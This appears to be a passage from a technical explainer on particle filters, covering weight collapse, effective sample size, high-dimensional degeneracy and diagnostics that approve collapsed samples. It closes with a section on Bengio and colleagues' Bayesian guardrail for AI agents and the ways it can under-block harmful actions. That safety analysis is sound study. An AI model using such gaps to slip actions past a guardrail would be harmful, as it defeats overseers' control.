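| A | 0 cm | 0 | 0.66 | 0.993 |
| B | 28 cm | −1 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| C | 40 cm | −2 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| D | 57 cm | −4 | 0.01 | 0.000000002 |
| E | 80 cm | −8 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

The usual summary of such weights is the effective sample size (ESS), which estimates how many particles still count:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(w^{(i)}\bigr)^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 5 when all five weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. After one measurement, it is 2.0.

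Log-likelihoods from independent measurements add. If four more measurements have the same gaps and the filter does not resample, the totals are 0, −5, −10, −20 and −40. Particle A then has 99% of the weight, and the ESS is 1.01. When one particle has nearly all the weight, the filter has undergone weight collapse, also called degeneracy. Only the gaps affect the weights, so A would have the same weight if it were a poor guess and the others were worse by the same amounts (see the next section).

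Resampling restores equal weights. Li, Sun and colleagues explain in *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters* (2013) that a common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. That threshold is 2.5 here, so the filter would resample after the first measurement. On average, the new sample would have 3.3 copies of A, 1.2 of B and 0.4 of C. The ESS would return to 5, but the five particles would occupy only 2.2 different positions on average.

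If the filter resampled only after the fifth measurement, there would be a 97% chance that all five new particles were copies of A. This loss of variety, called sample impoverishment, is greater when the weights are more uneven before resampling.

Resampling too often also does harm. Even when all the weights are equal, a large sample of $n$ particles loses about 37% of them if the software draws each replacement independently, because each particle has a $(1-1/n)^n \approx 0.37$ chance of never being chosen. More careful schemes, which keep the number of copies of each particle close to $n$ times its weight, avoid this particular loss.

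How quickly variety returns depends on the system. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) explain in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* that copies spread out quickly if the state changes with a lot of randomness, but not at all if it changes deterministically. Unknown constants are the worst case, because every copy keeps the original's value. Suppose the warehouse has two identical floors, the robot cannot change floors, and each particle includes a floor number. Once the last particle for the upper floor disappears, no later evidence can bring that hypothesis back.

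For a continuous constant, such as the diameter of a wheel, the software can add a little random noise to each copy. Fearnhead and Künsch warn that adding noise repeatedly can make the filter greatly overestimate its uncertainty unless the software also pulls the particles towards their average.

### Why collapse is worse in many dimensions

The robot's position and heading are only three numbers, but a global weather model has hundreds of millions. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied how the weights behave as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. In their basic case, the state consists of $d$ independent numbers, and the filter receives one measurement of each, with independent errors. It draws $n$ particles from its prediction and weights them using these measurements.

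They proved, under fairly weak conditions, that the largest weight tends to one as $n$ and $d$ both grow, unless $n$ grows at least exponentially with the cube root of $d$. The requirement is much stricter in the Gaussian case, where the predictions and measurement errors are both normally distributed. The weights collapse if $(\log n)/d$ tends to zero, and the filter's estimates become accurate if this ratio grows without limit. In *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) rigorously proved collapse under a nearly identical condition, that $(\log n)(\log d)/d$ tends to zero.

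Fearnhead and Künsch give a short informal argument for this. The log-likelihood of a particle is a sum of $d$ terms, one for each measurement. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal, and its standard deviation grows with $\sqrt d$. For particle $i$ it is roughly

$$\log g(y \mid x^{(i)}) \approx -\mu d + \sigma\sqrt d\,Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is a standard normal random number, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants. The term $-\mu d$ is the same for every particle, so it has no effect on the weights. If $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest of the $n$ random numbers, the ratio of the two largest weights is

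$$\frac{w_{(1)}}{w_{(2)}} \approx \exp\bigl(\sigma\sqrt d\,(Z_{(1)}-Z_{(2)})\bigr).$$

The gap between the two largest of $n$ normal random numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, which shrinks very slowly. It averages about 0.3 for 1,000 particles and 0.2 for a million. The exponent is therefore of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{\sqrt{2\log n}},$$

which grows without limit unless $\log n$ keeps pace with $d$. That requires the number of particles to grow exponentially with the dimension. The full proof also has to show that all the other weights become negligible in total.

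The next table applies this approximation to the Gaussian case where the state and the errors both have a variance of 1. The variance of the log-likelihood is then about 2.5 per dimension. The last two columns show the approximate ratio of the largest weight to the second-largest.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of log-likelihood | Ratio with 1,000 particles | Ratio with 1,000,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
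| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| 160 | 20 | 400 | 55 |

In 160 dimensions, even a million particles would leave the best one with about 55 times the weight of the next.

Bengtsson and colleagues also simulated the Gaussian case in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, with 316, 17,676 and 100,000 particles. These sample sizes are $d^{2.5}$ for each dimension $d$. They ran every combination of dimension and sample size 400 times. With the number of particles fixed, the largest weight moved towards one as the dimension grew. It also did so when the number of particles rose with the dimension, from 316 to 100,000.

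They then tried measurement errors with a Cauchy distribution, which an oceanographic study had proposed as a way to avoid collapse. Extreme errors are common under this distribution, so a particle loses less weight when its prediction is far from the measurement. The weights still collapsed in simulations with up to 400 dimensions and 3.2 million particles, though more slowly in one of the two versions.

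This concentration comes from having too few particles, not from decisive evidence. In the Gaussian case, the measurements reduce the variance of each component of the state only from 1 to 0.5, so the exact posterior remains quite uncertain in every direction. A collapsed sample, however, has almost no spread because it is essentially one point.

### How many particles a filter needs

*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, another paper from 2008, gives a sense of the numbers involved. In a similar Gaussian example with 200 dimensions, a filter needs at least $10^{11}$ particles. The same paper shows that the number required depends on how much the log-likelihood varies between particles, and only indirectly on the dimension. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the log-likelihood, then for large $\tau$, according to Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional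 systems*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{(1)}}\right] \approx 1 + \frac{\sqrt{2\log n}}{\tau}.$$

To keep the right-hand side constant, $\log n$ must grow in proportion to $\tau^2$. Doubling the variance therefore squares the number of particles needed. If 1,000 particles keep the largest weight at a given level, a problem with twice the variance needs about a million.

For linear Gaussian problems, Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, give the variance as

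$$\tau^2 = \sum_j \left(\tfrac12\lambda_j^2 + \lambda_j y_j^2\right).$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the filter's uncertainty about measurement $j$ before it arrives, as a variance relative to the sensor's noise, and $y_j$ is the measured value relative to the prediction. With $\lambda_j = 1$, the average of $y_j^2$ is 2, which gives the 2.5 per dimension in the table above. A measurement the filter could already predict well has a small $\lambda_j$ and adds little to the variance. *Exploring practical estimates of the ensemble size necessary for particle filters* (2015) points out that engineers can estimate these quantities with a simpler method, and so work out, before building a filter, how many particles it would need.

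A more general answer comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. Importance sampling means drawing a sample from one distribution and weighting it to represent another, which is what a particle filter does in each weighting step. The relevant quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the particles and $\nu$ is the posterior, the divergence is

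$$D(\nu\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\left[\log\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\nu\,\|\,\mu)$ between the posterior $\nu$ and the sampling distribution $\mu$ is zero when the two are identical, and large when the posterior is concentrated where the sampling distribution puts few particles. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a sample of roughly $\exp(D(\nu\,\|\,\mu))$ is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided the log density ratio $\log(d\nu/d\mu)$ is usually close to its average under $\nu$.

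In the linear Gaussian case, the divergence averaged over the possible measurements is the sum, over dimensions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the uncertainty before the measurement to the uncertainty after it. The exponential of this sum is the product of the ratios. If the robot's position is uncertain by 1 m in two directions and a measurement reduces this to 1 cm, the product is 100 × 100, so the filter needs about 10,000 particles, or roughly one for each 1 cm by 1 cm patch of the original area.

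In the simulations by Bengtsson and colleagues, the standard deviation fell by a factor of only $\sqrt2$ in each dimension, but across $d$ dimensions these factors multiply to $2^{d/2}$.

| Dimensions | Particles, growing as $d^{2.5}$ | Particles needed, $2^{d/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 32 |
| 50 | 17,676 | 34 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | $10^{15}$ |

For 200 dimensions the formula gives about $10^{30}$, far above the minimum of $10^{11}$ in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, which suggests the earlier paper used a less demanding standard of success.

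The result also applies to distributions other than the normal. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to simulating tosses of a fair coin and weighting the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. For 100 tosses, the divergence is 8.2, which corresponds to about 3,700 simulations, although random variation in the logarithm makes this figure uncertain by a factor of about 50. For 1,000 tosses, the divergence is 82, which corresponds to about $10^{36}$ simulations.

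### Why resampling does not solve the problem

These results concern a single round of weighting, but a filter works continuously and can resample between rounds. In *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) measured how fast the weights collapse by running filters in 10 to 50 dimensions and recording how long the ESS took to fall to 10. The time was roughly inversely proportional to the dimension and grew only with the logarithm of the number of particles.

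The collapse made the estimates worse than if the filters had ignored every measurement. Before receiving any measurements, the filters had a mean squared error of 1 per dimension, which an ideal filter would have reduced to 0.5. As the ESS approached 1, the error instead approached 2. With the weight on a single particle, the filter no longer averages over many guesses, and that particle may be far from the truth.

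Resampling copies existing particles, so its benefit comes only later, as the copies move on from more promising positions. Surace and colleagues found that the time this benefit takes to appear levels off as the dimension grows, while the time the weights take to collapse keeps shrinking. In high dimensions, the weights therefore collapse again before resampling has had much effect.

### When a filter can avoid collapse

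A filter can handle a very large state if only a few directions in it matter. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as the sum of the $\lambda_j$ in the variance formula. If this sum stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, the weights do not collapse, given enough particles. For example, if $\lambda_j = 1/j^2$, the sum never exceeds 1.65. If $\lambda_j = 1/j$, the sum grows without limit, but only reaches about 14 for a million dimensions. The robot has a low effective dimension as long as its sensors are not too accurate, but a very precise sensor can make 1,000 particles too few even for a state of only three numbers.

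Some methods soften the likelihood by raising it to a fixed power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gaps between log-likelihoods. With a power of one half, the largest weight among the five particles above would reach 0.99 after ten measurements instead of five. Bickel and colleagues show that softening only delays the collapse, because the gaps still grow with the dimension.

A better proposal, the distribution from which the filter draws its new particles, can help more. The basic filter moves particles without using the new measurement, so many end up in places that the measurement rules out. A filter can instead draw positions that fit both the robot's motion and the new measurement, then adjust the weights to account for this. Snyder analyses the "optimal" proposal, which produces the least variable weights.

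The benefit depends on how random the motion is. Suppose half the variance of the predicted state comes from uncertainty about the previous state and half from new random motion. Snyder's formulas then give the log weights a variance of 0.5 per dimension, compared with 2.5 for the basic filter. The same number of particles can therefore handle about five times as many dimensions. If the motion has no randomness, the proposal makes no difference. In either case, the number of particles has to grow exponentially with the variance of the log weights.

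Snyder compared the two proposals in 10, 40 and 160 dimensions, using 1,000 particles and 1,000 runs for each setting. The optimal proposal reduced collapse in every case, but weights near one became more common with both proposals as the dimension grew. In 160 dimensions, the basic filter's largest weight was close to one in more than 400 of the 1,000 runs.

Weather forecasters avoid the problem mainly through local updates. Their standard method, the ensemble Kalman filter, moves the particles towards the observations instead of weighting them. Morzfeld and colleagues note that it works with 50 to a few hundred particles, even for models with hundreds of millions of variables and millions of observations. Its success depends on letting each observation affect only nearby variables, so a pressure reading in Paris does not alter the estimated weather in Tokyo.

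A particle filter can apply the same principle by computing separate weights for each region. If a 100-dimensional problem consists of 100 independent parts, the filter can treat it as 100 one-dimensional problems, each of which needs only a few particles. The number of particles needed then doesn't depend on the number of parts.

Real regions are not fully independent, so separate weights introduce some bias. Fearnhead and Künsch explain that resampling each region separately can also create artificial jumps at the boundaries, where a particle combines pieces of different original particles. These jumps can cause serious errors in the next prediction if the model depends on differences between neighbouring points. Fearnhead and Künsch cite a filter that resamples in separate blocks and has an error bound that does not increase with the dimension, although the bound is small only away from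 the boundaries. Separate weighting also requires the effective dimension within each region to be small, and Morzfeld and colleagues did not estimate whether it is in real weather models.

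## Why a collapsed sample passes its own checks

Engineers use particle filters when the exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they have nothing to compare the particles with. They judge the sample by its own weights, using the effective sample size (ESS), an estimated variance or the largest weight. All three can detect a sample in which one particle holds most of the weight, but they can look as good for a sample that has lost the correct hypothesis as for one that represents the posterior well.

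### What the effective sample size leaves out

ESS measures how far the weights are from being equal. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, write the relationship as

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^{(i)}-\frac1n\right)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}}-\frac1n}.$$

The left side is the distance between the actual weights and equal weights, and it is zero when the ESS equals $n$. The ESS is therefore a good detector of weight collapse, and it fell to 1.01 in the five-particle example above.

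Resampling makes all the weights equal, so it resets the ESS to $n$ whichever particles survive. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that this happens even if all $n$ particles are copies of a single particle in a region of low posterior probability. If the five-particle filter then resampled and kept only copies of particle A, it would lose its other four hypotheses, but its ESS would rise from 1.01 to 5, the maximum.

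If the copies cannot move apart, the ESS then stays at its maximum. Identical particles all have the same likelihood $g$ for the next measurement, so each new weight is

$$\frac{\frac1n\,g}{n\cdot\frac1n\,g} = \frac1n.$$

The likelihood cancels out, so the weights would be the same whether the measurement matched the particles exactly or missed them by ten metres. Counting the distinct particles would reveal this kind of collapse, but not for long if the state changes at random. One prediction step moves the copies a few centimetres apart, and the count returns to $n$.

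Other formulas based on the weights have the same limitation. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) reviews a family of them, including one that uses the entropy of the weights and one that divides 1 by the largest weight. None of them uses the particles' positions, so a tight cluster can score as well as a wide spread. Martino and Elvira warn that equal weights can also occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when every particle lies in a tail of the posterior, where the density is often nearly flat.

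The ESS can be too high even before resampling. It only approximates the number of independent draws from the posterior that would produce an equally accurate estimate. Elvira and colleagues drew samples from one normal distribution and weighted them to represent another with the same spread but a different mean. The ESS was too high at every sample size they tried, and the excess grew as the means moved apart. With the means three standard deviations apart, the exact variance of the weights implies that 256 draws are worth about $256/e^9 \approx 0.03$ draws from the target, but the formula can't give a value below 1.

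The accuracy of an estimate also depends on the quantity being estimated, which the ESS doesn't take into account. Suppose the software draws 1,000 values directly from a standard normal distribution, so that every weight is equal and the ESS of 1,000 is correct. The sample is fine for estimating the average. But an operator may need to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, such as a value more than four standard deviations from the mean. That probability is about 0.00006, so 94% of such samples contain no disasters, and the software would estimate the probability as zero despite the perfect ESS.

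A low ESS does not always mean a bad estimate either. In another example, Elvira and colleagues drew from a distribution wider than the target, and the ESS sometimes understated the estimate's accuracy.

### A small variance from a bad sample

Another common check estimates how much the result would vary between samples. Let $\rho(x)$ be the ratio of the posterior density to the sampling density at $x$, which is the particle's weight before normalisation. To estimate the average of some function $f$ under the posterior, the software computes

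$$I_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\rho(x_i)$$

and estimates the variance of this result from the same particles:

$$v_n(f) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)\,\rho(x_i)-I_n(f)\bigr)^2.$$

It accepts the result once $v_n$ falls below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this test is flawed in principle. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a sample size no larger than

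$$\varepsilon^{-2}\,2^{\,1+\varepsilon^{-3}}$$

at which the estimated variance is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-4\varepsilon$. The same sample size works for every pair of distributions and every function $f$ whose average square under the posterior is at most 1. But the number of particles an accurate estimate needs can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem. On a hard enough problem, the test will therefore probably approve an estimate that is still far from accurate.

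For a tolerance of 0.1, though, the bound is about $2.14\times10^{303}$ particles, and the guaranteed probability is only 60%. No computer could draw that many, so the theorem does not show that the test fails at practical sample sizes. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether the bound can be lowered to a reasonable size.

Their coin example from the previous section does show a failure at practical sizes. It uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to stand in for tosses of one that lands heads 70% of the time. They set $f$ to 1 everywhere, so the correct result is exactly 1. In runs of up to a million simulations, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, even where the actual error showed that the estimate had not converged.

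The reason is easiest to see with only 100 simulations. A result with $k$ heads has the weight

$$\rho(k) = 1.4^{\,k}\times 0.6^{\,100-k},$$

which is 0.00016 for 50 heads, 4.3 for 62 and about 3,700 for 70. More than half the time, none of the 100 simulations has more than 62 heads. The estimate in those cases averages about 0.05, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.03. The correct value of 1 is nearly 30 standard deviations away. The large weights that would have raised both the estimate and its variance belong to results that the sample does not contain.

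Most software uses self-normalised versions, which divide by the total weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that these have the same problem, but their proof does not cover them. Dividing by the total doesn't make up for missing results. A self-normalised estimate of the average number of heads is a weighted average of the simulated results, so in the cases above it can't exceed 62, while the true average is 70.

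Using the sample to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and from that the number of particles needed, would probably not help either. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that a test is unlikely to work if it relies on the accuracy of an importance sampling estimate, since that accuracy is what the test is supposed to check.

### The largest weight and the million points

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different test. The software draws many samples of the same size, finds the largest weight's share of the total in each, and averages these shares:

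$$q_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max_i \rho(x_i)}{\sum_i \rho(x_i)}\right].$$

If $q_n$ is below a threshold such as 0.01, the sample size counts as large enough. The test uses only a ratio, so $\rho$ need only be known up to a constant factor. Its main disadvantage is that it requires drawing so many samples.

This test works well on the coins. If the best of 100 simulations has 62 heads, it usually holds more than half the total weight, which is a clear warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated $q_n$ from 500 samples at each size, and the estimates correctly showed that the small samples were inadequate. They also tried the test on a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had studied with random sampling, which was to count the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves. There $q_n$ was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to get small around 10,000, and was tiny at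 100,000.

They proved that $q_n$ must be small if the estimate is accurate. A small $q_n$ implies an accurate estimate only under extra conditions, and they give a counterexample. In a version with a million points, the target distribution puts just over half its probability on one special point and divides the rest equally among the others. The sampling distribution is uniform, so the weight $\rho$ is 0.5 for each ordinary point and 500,000.5 for the special one.

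A sample of 1,000 draws misses the special point with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Every weight in the sample is then equal. The table compares this sample with one that contains the special point once. The standard deviation is for the estimate with $f$ set to 1, as in the coin example.

| | Special point missed | Special point drawn once |
|---|---|---|
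| Probability of this outcome | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| ESS | 1,000 | 1.002 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0 | about 500 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Estimated probability of the special point (true value 50%) | 0% | 99.9% |

A safeguard that used any of these three diagnostics would accept the sample in the first column, although it leaves out half the target probability. The operator would not notice the failure, because every number they watch looks ideal. The diagnostics indicate a problem only in the rare sample that already includes the special point.

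Averaging over many samples does not help. The true value of $q_n$ is about 0.002, well under the threshold of 0.01. Even if one of 500 samples contained the special point, the average would rise only to about 0.003. The software would need about 693,000 draws to have a 50% chance of drawing the point.

No other formula based only on the normalised weights could solve this. If the target distribution instead gave all million points the same probability, the same 1,000 draws would be an ideal sample from it, and their weights would also all be 1/1,000. Any test that uses only these weights gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot reject the bad sample without also rejecting the good one.

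The same holds for any importance sample, because the normalised weight

$$w^{(i)} = \frac{\rho(x_i)}{\sum_j \rho(x_j)}$$

contains values of $\rho$ only at the sampled points. Changing the posterior everywhere else leaves the weights as they were. Weights compare the hypotheses in the sample with one another and carry no information about the hypotheses missing from it.

The weights before normalisation can reveal the problem. Over the whole sampling distribution, $\rho$ must average 1. In the sample that misses the special point, $\rho$ is 0.5 everywhere, so half the target probability must lie somewhere the sample missed. This check needs the exact value of $\rho$, but a particle filter can usually compute $\rho$ only up to an unknown constant, which normalisation cancels.

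### When more data makes the sample worse

A filter that estimates an unknown constant can lose the right answer even if its initial sample covered the range well. Gellert and Schlögl (2018), in *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation*, used a filter to estimate the volatility of a simulated series of random changes. They chose a case where the exact posterior is known, and measured the largest gap between its cumulative probabilities and the filter's. A gap of 0 means the two distributions match, and 1 means they have essentially no overlap.

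With a standard resampling filter, the gap approached 1 as observations accumulated. The exact posterior kept narrowing, but the particles could not move from their starting values. Eventually they were all copies of the starting value that had fitted best, so the filter gave that value all of its probability, even after the posterior had narrowed enough to exclude it.

Gellert and Schlögl also changed the true volatility after 10,000 steps. If the new value lies outside the range of the surviving particles, the weight moves to whichever particle is closest, even if that particle is far from the new value. They used a filter that adds a little random noise to each particle, which let the estimate move towards the new value, but very slowly. Adding more noise sped this up but made the estimate less stable.

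A similar problem affects FastSLAM, a particle filter that robots use to map an area while working out their own position. Each particle holds a complete path. Resampling copies whole paths, and further driving only extends them, so the early parts of the paths never regain their variety. Bailey, Nieto and Nebot (2006), in *Consistency of the FastSLAM algorithm*, found that the algorithm degenerates over time, regardless of how many particles it uses or how many landmarks surround the robot, and that in the long run it always understates its uncertainty.

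FastSLAM's best estimate can still be good. According to Bailey and colleagues, more particles make the average estimate more accurate, and the stated uncertainty may be sound in the short term. An operator could therefore have a usable map but be wrong to rely on the filter's confidence in it.

### A robot in the wrong place

In the kidnapped robot problem, roboticists test recovery from complete failure by moving a robot without giving its software any information about the move. The standard particle filter is unsuited to this test because there may be no particles left near the robot's new position (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2001, *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*).

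Suppose a forklift carries the warehouse robot from aisle 3 to aisle 7. The robot's wheels do not turn, so the prediction step leaves all 1,000 particles in aisle 3. If the distances to the shelves are the same in both aisles, the weights hardly change. If the distances differ, every particle fits the new readings badly, but normalisation scales the weights up to sum to 1 again, and the particles that fit least badly get the most weight. In both cases the particles stay close together, so a safeguard that stops the robot only when they spread over more than half a metre would let it drive on.

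A very accurate sensor can cause a similar failure without anyone moving the robot. Thrun and colleagues note that the basic filter fails completely with a perfect, noise-free one. Suppose the sensor's error is 1 cm and the two best particles miss the reading by 10 cm and 11 cm. Both are almost certainly wrong, since a particle at the true position would rarely miss by more than 3 cm. But the ratio of their likelihoods is

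$$\exp\left(\frac{11^2-10^2}{2}\right) = e^{10.5} \approx 36{,}000,$$

so the first particle gets 99.997% of the weight. The ESS would reveal this at first, but it returns to its maximum once the filter resamples.

Crowds can also make a filter overconfident. The software multiplies the likelihoods of the individual laser beams as if their errors were independent, but one person often blocks several beams at once. If one person blocks ten beams and each favours the wrong particle by a factor of 2.7, the combined factor is about 21,000. Thrun and colleagues suggest using only some of the beams in such cases. They also mention that practitioners commonly assume more sensor noise than there really is, which improves performance but means that the particles no longer represent the correct posterior.

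### Kalman filters that ignore new measurements

A Kalman filter can become overconfident without having any particles to lose. In its basic form it keeps a single best estimate and a stated variance $P$ for it. When a measurement with variance $R$ arrives, the estimate moves a fraction $P/(P+R)$ of the way towards it, and the stated variance becomes

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P\,R}{P+R}.$$

The measured value does not appear in this formula, so the stated variance shrinks by the same amount whether the measurement confirms the estimate or contradicts it.

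Suppose a filter assumes that a pallet is standing still, but the pallet creeps 1 cm between measurements. The sensor's error is 20 cm, and the filter starts with no information about the pallet's position. The filter's estimate is the average of all the readings so far, so it lags further and further behind the pallet's true position.

| Measurements | Stated error | Average true error |
|---|---|---|
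| 25 | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| 100 | 2 cm | 50 cm |
| 400 | 1 cm | 2 m |
| 10,000 | 0.2 cm | 50 m |

After 400 measurements, a new reading about 2 m from the estimate moves the estimate by only half a centimetre, while the pallet moves a full centimetre. Engineers call this divergence. It happens because the calculation takes for granted that the pallet is still, so the stated error never includes the chance that the pallet is moving.

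A filter can also become overconfident even when its model of motion is correct. The extended Kalman filter, the usual version for spacecraft, approximates the curved relationship between position and measurement with a straight line. When the initial uncertainty is large and the sensor is very precise, the filter's estimate of its own error can fall faster than the actual error. As Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop (2009) explain in *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, the filter then starts to give new measurements almost no weight, even when they are far from its predictions.

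They simulated a spacecraft that starts measuring its distance to another one with a laser from 1 km away. The initial position errors are 10 m per axis for one craft and 20 m for the other, or about 22 m combined if they are independent. A sideways error of 22 m changes the distance by

$$\sqrt{1000^2+22^2}-1000 \approx 0.24\text{ m}.$$

The straight-line approximation treats this change as zero. The laser's random error is only 10 cm, so the filter's estimated error along the line between the craft can be about 10 cm even when the approximation alone has caused an error of 24 cm.

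NASA dealt with this on the Space Shuttle through "underweighting", which deliberately makes the filter respond less to each measurement. The method's inventor, Lear, arrived at it by trial and error. When the stated position error was above 1,000 m, the software took the part of the expected measurement variance that came from its own uncertainty and increased it by 20%. With this adjustment, a single measurement can reduce the stated variance in the measured direction to no less than

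$$P\left(1-\frac{1}{1.2}\right) = \frac{P}{6},$$

however precise the sensor is. But the 1,000 m threshold applied to the filter's own stated error. If that figure was already far too low, the correction would not switch on.

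## Guardrails and agents that weigh rival hypotheses

The hypotheses in a sample can be about the effects of an action instead of a robot's position. A safeguard could then block the action if its probability of harm is high under any credible hypothesis, even if it is safe under the others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop such a guardrail and prove a limit on the risk it lets through.

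They illustrate it with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't exceed it.

Theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail considers only those with enough posterior probability. Suppose theory A has 95% of the posterior and gives an action a 0.1% probability of harm, while theory B has 5% and gives the same action a 90% probability of harm. The weighted average is 4.6%, so a guardrail that averages and blocks anything above 5% would let the action through. A guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm from any plausible theory would block it, provided B counts as plausible.

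This safeguard still depends on confidence, because limiting the probability of harm is the same as requiring a minimum confidence that the action is safe. If every theory under consideration predicts that a dangerous action is safe, the guardrail does not block it.

### Which theories count as plausible

The operator chooses a plausibility cutoff $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The software ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data $D$, and keeps theory $n$ if

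$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} P(\tau_m \mid D).$$

With a cutoff of 0.04, the set includes theory B, and the guardrail's estimate of harm is 90%. With a cutoff of 0.1, the set excludes B, and the estimate is 0.1%, far below the weighted average. A high cutoff can therefore make this guardrail less cautious than one that uses the weighted average.

The main result covers data whose distribution may change over time. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability (its probability before any data arrive), and $S_\alpha$ the set of theories that pass the cutoff. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

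$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

at every time and for every action.

The proof relies on the fact that data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The probability that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If the prior is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever drops below 0.5%. The set includes every theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$, so setting $\alpha$ just below 0.5% keeps the true theory in the set permanently with a probability of at least 95%. As long as the set contains the true theory, its highest estimate is at least the true probability.

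The bound requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior, and the operator has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing that prior. The more theories there are, the less prior probability each can have. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs a cutoff below 0.00000005. Such a low cutoff lets in many far-fetched theories, some of which may assign a high probability of harm to harmless actions.

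If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the guardrail doesn't need a cutoff. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this theory's estimate of the probability of harm is eventually at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

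### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with 10 arms. Each arm has a known list of ten digits, each zero or one, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent initially treats them all as equally likely.

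The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a fixed threshold, set at roughly the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 pulls, or when the guardrail blocks every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared their guardrail with one that averages over all theories and a "cheating" one that knows the hidden list. With $\alpha$ close to 0, their guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent had few explosions but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging one, sometimes a little better or worse.

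Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Keeping the risk over 25 pulls below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull. An operator setting a per-action limit therefore has to consider how many actions the agent will take.

The experiment also measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee required a cutoff $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and any cutoff above about 0.001 had no guarantee. But at large values of $\alpha$, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guaranteed.

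That success rate came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when $\alpha$ was large. An operator looking only at the overall rate would have missed this.

One possible reason is the rule for keeping theories. When all theories are equally probable, as at the start of an episode, the set contains at most $1/\alpha$ theories. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail uses 10 of the 1,024 theories, and the software's tie-breaking determines which ten.

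### Theories missing from the sample

The software could check all 1,024 theories in the bandit problem, but a realistic problem has far too many to list. One option is to sample theories from the posterior and look for the most alarming one. If a theory has posterior weight $w$, the probability that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-w)^n$.

| Posterior weight of the warning theory | Missing from 20 draws | Missing from 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it |
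|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

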